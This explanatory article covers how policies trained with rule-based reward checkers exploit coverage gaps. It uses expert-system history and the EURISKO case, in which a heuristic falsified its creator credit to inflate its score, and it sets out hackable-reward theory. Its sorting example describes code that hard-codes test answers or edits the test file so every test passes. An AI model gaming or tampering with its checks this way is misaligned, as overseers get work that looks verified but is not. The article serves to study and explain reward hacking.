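# How learning agents exploit gaps in hand-built rule checkers used as reward

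## How a rule checker becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its outputs. A scoring procedure gives each output a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use this method after an initial phase of learning from text, mainly to improve mathematics, programming and other reasoning. The scoring procedure is often a program that applies rules developers wrote in advance, such as requiring the final number to match the answer key or the code to pass a set of tests. Such a program takes little compute and gives the same output the same score every time. But developers can only write rules for the cases they thought of, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever the program accepts, including bad outputs.

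### Policy, checker and intended reward

The system in training is called the policy. A policy describes behavior, and for a language model it consists of the probability π(y|x) of each possible output y given a prompt x, such as a question or an instruction. The checker applies rules written in advance to turn an output into a reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the checker accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it. Many papers call the checker a verifier, and *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open language models, gave this setup its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

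The standard mathematical framework assumes that maximizing reward amounts to completing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) questioned that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where they separated intended rewards from observed ones. The intended reward is the score the designer would give on seeing the full output, and the observed reward is the number the learner receives.

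For most tasks, nobody can work out the intended reward of every output, so a checker stands in for it. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing tasks with an oracle, a more trusted evaluator that supplies the intended reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A short program computes the right answer, 79.637, so the researchers could deliberately put faults into the checker and compare its scores with the correct ones throughout training.

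A checker's false positives are outputs it accepts even though they fail the real task, and its false negatives are outputs it rejects even though they succeed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), gives an example of a false negative in which a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key contains "1/2", although the two are equal. What counts as an error also depends on what the designer wants. A correct answer reached through invalid steps is a success if only the answer matters, but Gupta and Joshi note that it is a false positive if the reasoning matters too.

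### One training step

A common algorithm for learning from such verdicts is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average.

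A step begins when the policy produces a group of outputs to one prompt. The checker gives each output i a reward r_i, and the algorithm computes the advantage of that output:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation from the rewards in the group. It then changes the policy's parameters to make outputs with positive advantage more likely and outputs with negative advantage less likely.

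Suppose that, to allow for rounding, the checker for the sum above accepts any answer within 1 percent of 79.637. (Egashira and colleagues tested a fault of this type.) The policy produces eight outputs. One gives 79.637. Another contains a subtraction error and gives 79.537, which is wrong but within the tolerance. The checker rejects the other six, which are further off. With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The last column of the table gives the advantages a perfect checker would have produced.

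| Number of outputs | Answer | Intended reward | Checker's reward | Advantage | Advantage with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.637 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| 1 | 79.537 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| 6 | further off | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The right output and the wrong one get identical advantages, and the update contains no other information to distinguish them. *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output, so the faulty subtraction becomes more likely along with the rest of the wrong output. The right output's advantage also drops from +2.65 to +1.73 because it is no longer the only accepted one.

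In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) worked out the general formula for advantages when rewards are 0 or 1. If the checker accepts a share p of the outputs, each accepted output has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each rejected one an advantage of −√(p/(1−p)). Accepted outputs therefore have a larger advantage when they are rarer. If the policy had missed the right answer in the example, 79.537 would have been the only accepted output, with an advantage of +2.65. If all eight outputs get the same reward, none differs from the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to training. One later variant, which Gupta and Joshi mention, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the original example, it would give the right answer and the accepted wrong answer the same advantage of +0.75, and each rejected output −0.25.

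Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves, and neither depends on whether the output is right. The algorithm caps how much credit it gives for changing an output's probability in a single update, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

This step is then repeated many times. To train the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 32 questions per step with 16 outputs each, for 10,400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That comes to about 5.3 million scored outputs, far more than people could read. Mroueh proved that, in an idealized version of the procedure, repetition raises the probability of acceptance above that of the starting model. The proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so, as Gupta and Joshi observe, the algorithm amplifies false positives along with everything else the checker accepts. *ReSyn*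 (2026), which presents a way to automatically generate practice environments for reasoning models, describes training as moving the model toward "solutions that pass the verifiers".

### Three kinds of checker

A symbolic checker tests the output by exact operations on text, numbers or code. For school mathematics problems, *Tulu 3* extracts the last number in the output and compares it with the answer key. For instructions about form, it uses a separate function for each type of constraint. The function for "use no commas" needs only to search for a comma, so a nonsense reply without commas passes. Checkers for programs run the code against test cases, and proof checkers examine each step of a formal derivation.

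A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for one task. A judge, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) add up the weights of the criteria that the output meets and divide by the total weight. Suppose a prompt asks whether ibuprofen is safe alongside a blood thinner, and the rubric checks whether the reply warns of bleeding (weight 1.0), advises asking a doctor (0.7) and is brief (0.3). A brief reply that warns of bleeding but doesn't advise asking a doctor gets 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. Adding an invented dosage to that reply doesn't lower its score, because no criterion covers dosage. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish between such omissions in the rubric and errors by the judge, who may credit a criterion that the reply does not meet. A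 more accurate judge reduces the judging errors but not the omissions in the rubric.

Rubrics and symbolic checkers overlap. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a single exact check is a rubric with one criterion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), one rubric can mix criteria that a fixed function can check, such as whether the reply contains the correct option letter, with criteria that require understanding language.

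A third source of rules is a description of a field or an organization written for another purpose. One example is an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field, their relations and the constraints on them. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) draws rewards from a medical knowledge graph, which is simpler than an ontology. It stores facts as triples of the form (head, relation, tail), such as a disease, "causes", and a symptom. Each training question comes with the chain of triples that leads to its answer. Part of the reward is the share of the chain's terms that the model's reasoning mentions. If the chain has four one-word terms and the reasoning mentions three, the share is 0.75. Only the presence of the words counts, so reasoning that connects them wrongly gets the same share as reasoning that connects them well.

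Company rules can serve the same purpose. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build working AI agents, includes an airline reservations desk with a simulated customer. Its checker accepts a conversation if the agent tells the customer every required fact and leaves the reservations database in the state that a list of reference actions would produce. A language model also grades whether the agent followed the airline's rules, but that grade has zero weight. The task comes from τ²-bench, whose airline rules Cao (2026) audited in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*. Cao found that the rules forbid modifying a basic economy flight but do not address cancelling it and booking another, which can have the same effect. Both works evaluate finished agents rather than train them, but this kind of score could be used directly as a reward.

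### Why developers chose rules

The main alternative to a rule checker is a learned reward model, a neural network trained on human judgments to predict which outputs people would prefer. It can score any kind of text, but Gunjal and colleagues note that it tends to respond to length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who compared the outputs, and that it needs many comparisons. A rule checker needs no such data. Rubrics also have criteria that a person can read and change, and they extend training to open-ended tasks. However, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), they depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Scale was also Kansal and Jha's reason for using a knowledge graph, which supplies rewards for intermediate reasoning without experts having to label each step.

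The most influential argument for rule-based rewards is that learned reward models are susceptible to reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward without doing the intended task. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this risk in large-scale training as the first reason DeepSeek used only accuracy and format rules for reasoning tasks. Retraining the reward model would also take more computation and complicate the process. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general requests such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to hacking. *Tulu 3* offers some independent support for leaving them out, since rule rewards alone worked better on a set of school mathematics problems than rule rewards combined with a reward model's scores.

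The idea that rule checkers resist gaming is still a hypothesis. DeepSeek's observation is about learned reward models, and a checker can be harder to game than those and still have holes that training will find. Mroueh writes only that verifiable rewards "are thought to be less prone to reward hacking". The Tulu 3 experiments already gave some reason for doubt. When the developers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy moved further and its average score across other tests usually fell, even though rules supplied the reward. DeepSeek also acknowledges that reliable rules are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. Resistance to gaming may therefore differ between a proof checker and a list of criteria for medical advice.

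### Exploiting a gap and tampering with the checker

A policy can earn high reward for bad output in two ways, which call for different remedies. Suppose it must write a function that sorts lists, and the checker runs the function on three test lists. The policy could write a function that has no sorting method and only returns stored answers for those three lists. This output passes the unchanged tests by exploiting a coverage gap, a set of outputs that the rules do not treat as their authors intended. The policy could also write code that edits the test file so that every test passes, in which case the original rules no longer decide the reward.

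*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses the term reward gaming for exploiting a flaw in the reward function and reward tampering for interfering with the process that computes it. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction. In one of their examples of tampering, a capable agent might set its own score by using a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through certain sequences of moves. Better rules can in principle close a gap in the reward function, but they can't stop a policy that can overwrite them, which is a separate problem of access and permissions.

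## What expert systems showed about hand-written rules

Both problems are older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers and companies built expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to one narrow kind of problem, such as identifying an infection or checking a computer order. Most stored this knowledge in a rule base, a set of if-then rules that people wrote by hand. The builders documented where those rules fell short and what the repairs required. One builder also saw what happened when a program called EURISKO searched for high scores under hand-written rules in 1981.

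### How builders made a rule base

To build an expert system, a knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, wrote if-then rules for what the expert seemed to be doing, ran them on real cases, and went back to the expert whenever the result was wrong. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes this process for PUFF, a system that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford used 100 cases, chosen to span the range of diseases, to extract 55 rules from a lung specialist. The rules sometimes surprised the specialist because they had gaps, contradicted each other, or led logically to wrong diagnoses. Repairing the rules removed most of these problems. On 150 further cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the researchers defined agreement. The process took less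 than 50 hours of the specialist's time.

A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules. PUFF borrowed its engine from MYCIN, an earlier Stanford system that diagnosed blood infections and recommended drugs. One of MYCIN's rules, slightly reworded, was:

- IF the culture came from the patient's blood,
- and the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test),
- and the organism is rod-shaped,
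- and the patient is a compromised host (someone with weakened defenses against infection),
- THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN worked backward from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, the engine looked for rules whose conclusions name one, including this rule, and checked their conditions. Suppose the laboratory has found gram-negative rods in a blood culture, which satisfies the first three conditions. If the record doesn't settle whether the patient is a compromised host, the engine treats that as a new question and looks for rules that answer it. If the answer is yes, the rule fires and *Pseudomonas* becomes a candidate, with 0.6 expressing the expert's confidence in the rule. The engine would drop a rule for streptococcus here because that rule requires round bacteria. Several rules can support different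 organisms, and MYCIN kept every candidate above a threshold when it recommended treatment.

Feigenbaum reports that in a preliminary evaluation outside the clinic, most members of an expert panel rated MYCIN's decisions the same as, or as good as, their own in 90 percent of cases. But such a system can only combine the rules it has. If nobody wrote a rule for an organism, the system leaves it off the list of candidates, with no failed condition and no warning.

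### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum called acquiring specialist knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building expert systems. It became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, meaning that turning what experts know into explicit rules is slow and expensive.

Building expert systems took skilled labor, which was scarce. *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* estimates that there were perhaps twenty or thirty knowledge engineers in the world, with demand for three or four times as many. They learned the trade by working on expert systems for several years, as there was no better way to teach it. Experts were scarce too. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reviewed three projects and concluded that the best experts are usually the people their employers can least spare. A small demonstration took a few months, but a system that could work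 in the field took years to build and tens of worker-years of labor.

Feigenbaum's group tried to avoid the interviews in one area of chemistry. Their program META-DENDRAL inferred rules about how molecules break apart from measurements of molecules with known structures. In some tests it reproduced rules that experts had supplied earlier, and for one complex family of molecules it found rules that chemists had not yet worked out. This approach needed many cases with known answers, which many fields lacked.

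### What experts leave out

Experts omit some knowledge because they don't realize they have it. Feigenbaum wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that drawing this knowledge out takes painstaking analysis of many specific problems. Bobrow and colleagues advise engineers to watch experts solve problems instead of only asking them to describe their methods.

Pride was a Xerox expert system for designing the mechanism that moves paper through a copier. Before writing any code, the Pride team compiled a design document of over 20 closely typed pages, with more than 100 pages of appendixes. The experts read it and corrected errors and omissions. The engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following the document exactly, which exposed knowledge the experts had been applying without stating. If experts state such knowledge only when a case calls for it,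 a rule base will be most complete around the cases somebody thought to try.

Other omissions come from context that the expert and the engineer share. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, give the example of a seemingly harmless medical rule: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has x. This may be wrong if the patient misunderstood the question, misremembered or had a reason to lie. Human readers supply such exceptions without noticing, because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are. To show how little of this knowledge a program has, Lenat and colleagues rewrite the rule with arbitrary labels: if the result of F083(A, B, C) was D, conclude F002(B, C). Nothing in this version suggests an exception. An engineer could list the topics that patients lie about, but might miss some, and the list would go out of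 date as social attitudes changed.

Hand-written rules often omit rare cases because covering them takes too much work. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, estimate that many practical tasks need only 50 to 1,000 rules for competent performance. Doubling that number takes a system much of the way to covering almost everything experts know. Each added rule helps less often because it handles a rarer case, so a team with limited access to its expert has good reason to stop before writing these rules.

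Hand-written rules can miss cases that nobody thought of. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* recounts an example from Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who opposed military uses of expert systems. In the 1960s, a computer system reported a Soviet attack after radar signals bounced off the moon, a case its programmer had not anticipated.

Relying on one expert can leave more gaps in the rules. The Dipmeter Advisor interpreted measurements from oil wells using rules from a single expert. According to Bobrow and colleagues, its builders learned late in development that this expert's style differed greatly from that of several others in the field.

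### Brittleness

These omissions mattered more because a rule base usually failed abruptly at the edge of its knowledge, without any sign that it had reached the edge. Lenat and colleagues quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who in 1983 called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and "usually do not recognize their own limitations". Lenat and Feigenbaum compare an expert system's competence to a high plateau that ends in a sudden drop. People also do worse outside their specialty, but their performance declines more gradually because they can draw on layers of more general knowledge.

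Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine describing a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body to a program that diagnoses skin diseases. The program might diagnose measles, because the car could meet every condition it checks. No rule requires the patient to be a person, since no doctor would think to mention that.

Another of their examples is a program that schedules the machines in a factory. Someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realize that the machine can still be used for large parts, but that small ones might fall through. A typical expert system can't work this out, because it represents the machine at a single level of detail, which its builders chose in advance. The measles diagnosis and the scheduling failure are both coverage gaps, the first caused by a missing condition and the second by a description that is too coarse.

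High test scores don't rule out such failures. PUFF's 150 test cases were new to the system, but they were all lung patients, so they didn't show how it would handle anything else. *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems* (Karp and Wilkins, 1989) notes that critics often dismissed the first expert systems as inherently unable to handle novel problems or detect their own limits.

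### Cyc and the attempt to add common sense

Lenat's remedy was to give programs the general knowledge that people fall back on. In the mid-1980s he started the Cyc project at MCC, a research organization in Texas. The plan was to enter everyday knowledge by hand, including facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

Lenat and colleagues worked through how this could repair the interview rule. Cyc has a record for each kind of action, with links to more general kinds. Asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying, which is a kind of two-way communication. The record for communication includes the constraints that the listener must understand the speaker and the speaker must want to communicate. The record for remembering requires the memory to be accurate. To find exceptions, the program collects the constraints from every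 step of the interview and negates each one. It then proposes that the rule fails if the patient didn't understand the question, didn't want to give the true answer, or misremembered, or if the doctor misunderstood the reply.

This procedure finds exceptions that the rule's author forgot, but Lenat and colleagues concede that the list is never complete. Each step consists of smaller steps that can also fail. For example, the patient might be deaf, and the doctor might take silence for "I don't know". More detail keeps producing exceptions, though increasingly unlikely ones.

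Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast that fewer than a million records would bring a significant improvement. They expected this to take about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. One estimate behind the figure came from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who assumed that a person forms four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, or 800,000 over 200,000 hours. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading than people could teach it by hand.

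The project ran decades past that schedule. Lenat was still leading it, at the company Cycorp, when he died in 2023, and machine reading had not replaced entering knowledge by hand. Cyc never became a standard component that builders of narrow rule bases could add to fix the brittleness of their systems.

### Why XCON worked, and what it cost to maintain

An incomplete rule base could still be very useful. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure its computers. XCON took a customer's order, added or replaced parts until the order was complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the about 90 components fit together. Three earlier attempts to automate this job had failed, partly because conventional programs made it hard to see how pieces of knowledge interacted.

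Bobrow and colleagues report that the 1980 prototype had about 750 rules and a database of about 4,000 parts. By 1986 the system had about 3,500 rules and configured more than 97 percent of the orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers. DEC had invested more than 50 person-years in the system, but Bobrow and colleagues had heard that it was repaying its development cost every few months.

XCON did not begin at that level. The prototype kept making mistakes, and DEC almost canceled it three times. The company then made repair a permanent job. A group sorted the reported problems into wrong part descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the input, and confusion on the part of the person reporting. Except in cases of confusion, a specific person was responsible for the fix. Bobrow and colleagues break down the roughly 2,500 rules that DEC added after the prototype:

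| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of the system's knowledge | just under 40% |
| Minor refinements to improve output | 10% |
| New types of computer | about 35% |
| A wider task, such as laying out cables | about 15% |

About half of the growth therefore came from refining what the system already did, and the rest from changes in DEC's products and in the task.

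XCON became harder to repair as it grew, partly because its rules interacted and a single fix could require redesigning a whole set of them. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language to make maintenance easier.

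XCON benefited from DEC's control over the range of cases. Customers ordered from DEC's own products, and the company knew in advance when a new product would require new rules. Bobrow and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that are valuable, bounded and routine, take an expert an hour or two, and require little common sense. People could also handle what the rules didn't cover. XCON took over the repetitive work of DEC's technical editors and left them the more interesting problems, while Pride prompted the human designer for guidance when its suggestions failed. Under these conditions, a rule base can work well for years despite its gaps, but a program that searches for high-scoring designs doesn't stay within the usual range of cases.

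### EURISKO

Before starting Cyc, Lenat had built such a program, EURISKO, at Stanford. He designed it to invent new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields such as mathematics and chip design. Lenat (1983) explains that the program stored every concept and heuristic as a record with named entries. One entry, called Worth, gave a score from 0 to 1,000 for how useful the item had been. Another recorded which person or heuristic had created it.

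In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to prepare for a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. More than 100 pages of rules governed costs, weapons, armor and damage. A fleet could have up to 100 different ships with about 50 parameters each, so nobody could try every design. Lenat described the game to the program in 146 hand-written concepts and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun.

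EURISKO then repeatedly altered a fleet within the rules, simulated a battle against another fleet, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the differences into new design rules for the next alterations. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with huge guns. The game's designers had also used a detailed mathematical model to calculate that about 20 giant ships would be best. In a typical tournament battle, the opponent sank about 15 of EURISKO's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. After four exchanges, the opponent had 1 ship left and EURISKO had 46. EURISKO's fleet won the tournament, although Lenat had never played the game before.

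Some features of the fleet made sense only under the game's rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to operate the ship at full strength. Most ships also carried a single laser that was useless in combat but absorbed damage because of how the rules distributed hits.

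The program found another advantage by accident when a lifeboat survived a simulated battle because no enemy weapon could hit it. The final fleet therefore included one tiny, extremely agile ship. In the last round, Lenat explained to his opponent that if the battle went badly, he could leave this ship at the front, withdraw the others for repair and start again as often as he liked. The opponent surrendered without fighting.

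All of these designs were legal. Lenat describes them as loopholes that the game's designers had not foreseen, and remarks that any 100-page model of the real world is "bound to be incomplete and have rough edges". He thinks the program's lack of common sense helped. Human players applied ideas from real life and arrived at the kind of fleet the designers expected, whereas EURISKO had few preconceptions. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on the intended reward. The fleet won the tournament, which was Lenat's aim, but it would have offered little to someone who wanted insights into real naval design.

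The organizers changed the rules for 1982. They prohibited repairs during battle, for example, which made the tiny ship almost worthless. But the new rules also had loopholes, and EURISKO won again, this time mostly with fast ships that had no armor. Many of its 1981 designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics still worked. One of them, to choose designs just short of extreme, quickly led to an almost defenseless ship that filled a key role in the new fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then threatened to end the tournaments if EURISKO won a third time, so he stopped competing.

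Lenat helped EURISKO by reviewing its results after every 12 hours or so of computing, removing heuristics he considered invalid, and rewarding ones he liked. He gives himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40 percent. A similar but less extreme fleet took second place that year, so human players had also noticed some of the same weaknesses in the rules.

In another case, the program exploited its own scoring system. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why at first, so he monitored it. He found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its score even though it had discovered nothing. In Johnson's slightly different version, the heuristic looked through new concepts for the ones with the highest Worth and entered its name as their creator.

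H59 could attach its name to any conjecture that passed the test for a good one, so a stricter test would not have stopped it. Lenat writes that this sort of trick was particularly hard to prevent, because EURISKO's heuristics had access to all of its code, including any safeguards he might add. He eventually stopped it by protecting a small part of the code from changes by the rest of the system. The Traveller fleets exploited gaps in the game's rules, and the organizers responded with new rules. H59's trick was closer to tampering, because it falsified a record on which the scoring depended. Both exploits could arise without any intention to cheat, since EURISKO produced many variants and kept the ones that scored well.

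### Cases from the world and cases selected by score

People who write reward checkers face the same difficulties as people who build expert systems. They have to put their knowledge into words, they leave out what seems obvious or rare, and nothing in the finished rules shows when a case falls outside what they had in mind. However, a reward checker's cases come from the learning agent, unlike those of an expert system.

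XCON's orders came from customers who weren't trying to get a bad configuration past the rules. If one order in 10,000 hit a gap in them, about one configuration in 10,000 went wrong. A reward checker, by contrast, grades a policy that is trained on its verdicts. If one output in 10,000 is wrong but accepted, training raises that frequency whenever such an output appears among rejected ones.

Errors in a reward checker are also harder to notice than errors in XCON were. When XCON configured a computer wrongly, the customer's delivery was delayed, so DEC had a reason to investigate and correct the rules. In training, a false positive earns the same reward as a real success, so developers need another way to find mistakes before they can correct the rules, such as an oracle or people who read a sample of the outputs.

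Like reward training, EURISKO used scores to decide what to try next, which makes it a closer comparison than XCON. But EURISKO could change a ship's crew from 100 to 101 directly, and Lenat was there to remove unpromising ideas. A language model has to produce an output before the checker can reward it. A gap in the rules may therefore have no effect on training if the model almost never produces an output that exploits it.

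## When an incomplete checker can be exploited

For a given prompt, let S be the set of outputs that the checker accepts and I the set that its designer would want it to accept. The false positives are S \ I, the outputs in S but not in I, and the false negatives are I \ S. A coverage gap is a group of false positives or false negatives that occur because no rule covers them or because a rule is too coarse. Other wrong verdicts come from mistakes such as a wrong entry in the answer key. In the earlier arithmetic example, I contains only 79.637, while the 1 percent tolerance puts every number from about 78.84 to 80.43 into S.

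### The default verdict

A checker has to return some verdict on outputs its author never considered, and this default verdict determines which kind of error the checker can make on them. Under default reject, the author writes rules for acceptance, and the accepted set S contains only the outputs those rules cover, so a good output that no rule covers is a false negative. Under default accept, the author writes rules for rejection, and any bad output they don't cover ends up in S as a false positive.

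Answer checkers for mathematics usually reject by default. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes them as large sets of hand-written rules that decide whether two answers are equivalent. A checker with no rule for differences in spacing can reject "f(x)=2x" because the answer key has "f(x) = 2 x". *TinyV* (2025) gives this example.

Test suites accept programs by default and reject only those that fail a test. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models against these tests and rechecked the rewarded programs with about 100 tests per exercise. Some rewarded programs failed the larger suite. In the main experiment, about 48 percent of the reward given to those programs went to code with real bugs.

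A checker's default applies only where no rule does, so checkers that accept by default and checkers that reject by default can both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that rejects by default but accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. They also report an attempt to repair weak test suites with tests written by language models, but 61.9 percent of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

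Computer security has long faced the same choice. In a 1975 tutorial (reproduced for a university course in Levchenko's *Principles*, 2017), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended granting access only on explicit permission. A mistake in such a system tends to lock out a legitimate user, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let in an unauthorized user, which can go unnoticed. Massacci, a researcher at the University of Trento, points out that this argument assumes refusing access is safe.

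Rejecting by default can harm training, because when the checker rejects a correct answer and accepts another output in the same group, the correct answer becomes less likely. These false negatives can also go unnoticed, since no user is there to report them. But a false negative never rewards a wrong output, so accepting by default is more dangerous where exploitation is the concern.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

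S and I describe a checker that only accepts or rejects. Many checkers give graded scores, and a policy produces a mixture of outputs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore compared whole policies. Let J₁(π) be the average intended reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average reward from the checker. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

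J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, π gets a higher score from the checker even though it is worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, its reward and the owner's are an unhackable pair as long as it follows a fixed plan, because a plan that earns more is never worse for the owner. If only the attic earns a reward, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

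The pair that was unhackable becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, one robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. On average, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0.9, even though the first is worth 1 to the owner and the second is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general for finite environments. Across all stochastic policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The proof uses the fact that average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. A policy can therefore give up a little of what the checker rewards and gain a lot of what it doesn't check, as the second robot does.

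A language model is a stochastic policy. If every distribution over outputs is possible, a single wrong verdict makes an accept-or-reject checker hackable, unless the checker accepts everything or nothing. Suppose one policy gives the right answer half the time and a wrong answer that the checker rejects the other half. It averages 0.5 on both the checker's reward and the intended reward. A second policy gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts the other 60 percent. It averages 1.0 on the checker's reward but 0.4 on the intended reward.

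False negatives alone can also make a checker exploitable. A policy that always gives a right answer in a notation the checker rejects scores 0, less than a policy that is right half the time in the accepted notation. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" because it counts such cases, even though training is unlikely to discover complex behavior that is valuable but earns little reward. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

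The result still holds if the set is restricted to policies that come close to the maximum reward, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. It covers any set with "volume", which roughly means that every probability can vary a little independently of the others.

For any finite set of policies and any intended reward, however, Skalse and colleagues showed how to find an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended one. They gradually change the intended reward toward one that would reverse the ranking of two policies, and stop where the two are tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on a single line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in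 the reverse order, or all equal.

Choosing among five saved versions of a model is a finite case, but training can't usefully be treated as one, because small changes to the parameters shift the probabilities almost continuously. The theorem also shows only that some unhackable reward exists, not that a particular checker is unhackable.

### Attributes the checker leaves out

The loss from a hackable pair may be trivial or serious. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much is lost when a reward omits some of the attributes people care about.

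Suppose a policy divides ten units of effort among the accuracy, clarity and safety of a medical reply. Each attribute is worth the square root of the effort it receives, and the checker scores only accuracy and clarity.

| Effort on accuracy, clarity, safety | Checker's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 8 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

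A policy that starts in the first row and moves down the table improves on both measures until it reaches the equal split. After that, the checker's score keeps rising while the true value falls. Taking the last bit of effort from safety lowers the true value the most. Moving 0.01 units of effort from the other two attributes back to safety would lower the checker's score by about 0.002 but raise the true value by about 0.098.

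Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes. The proof assumes that the attributes compete for limited resources and that the reward always increases with each attribute it includes.

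The final state may still be acceptable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimization is certain to push true value below any chosen level. The first is that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns tend to ensure. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can become bad enough to pull true value that low. The square-root example doesn't meet the second condition, because effort can't go below zero and true value stops falling at 4.47. A real medical reply might come closer to meeting it, since a dangerous dosage is much worse than no safety advice.

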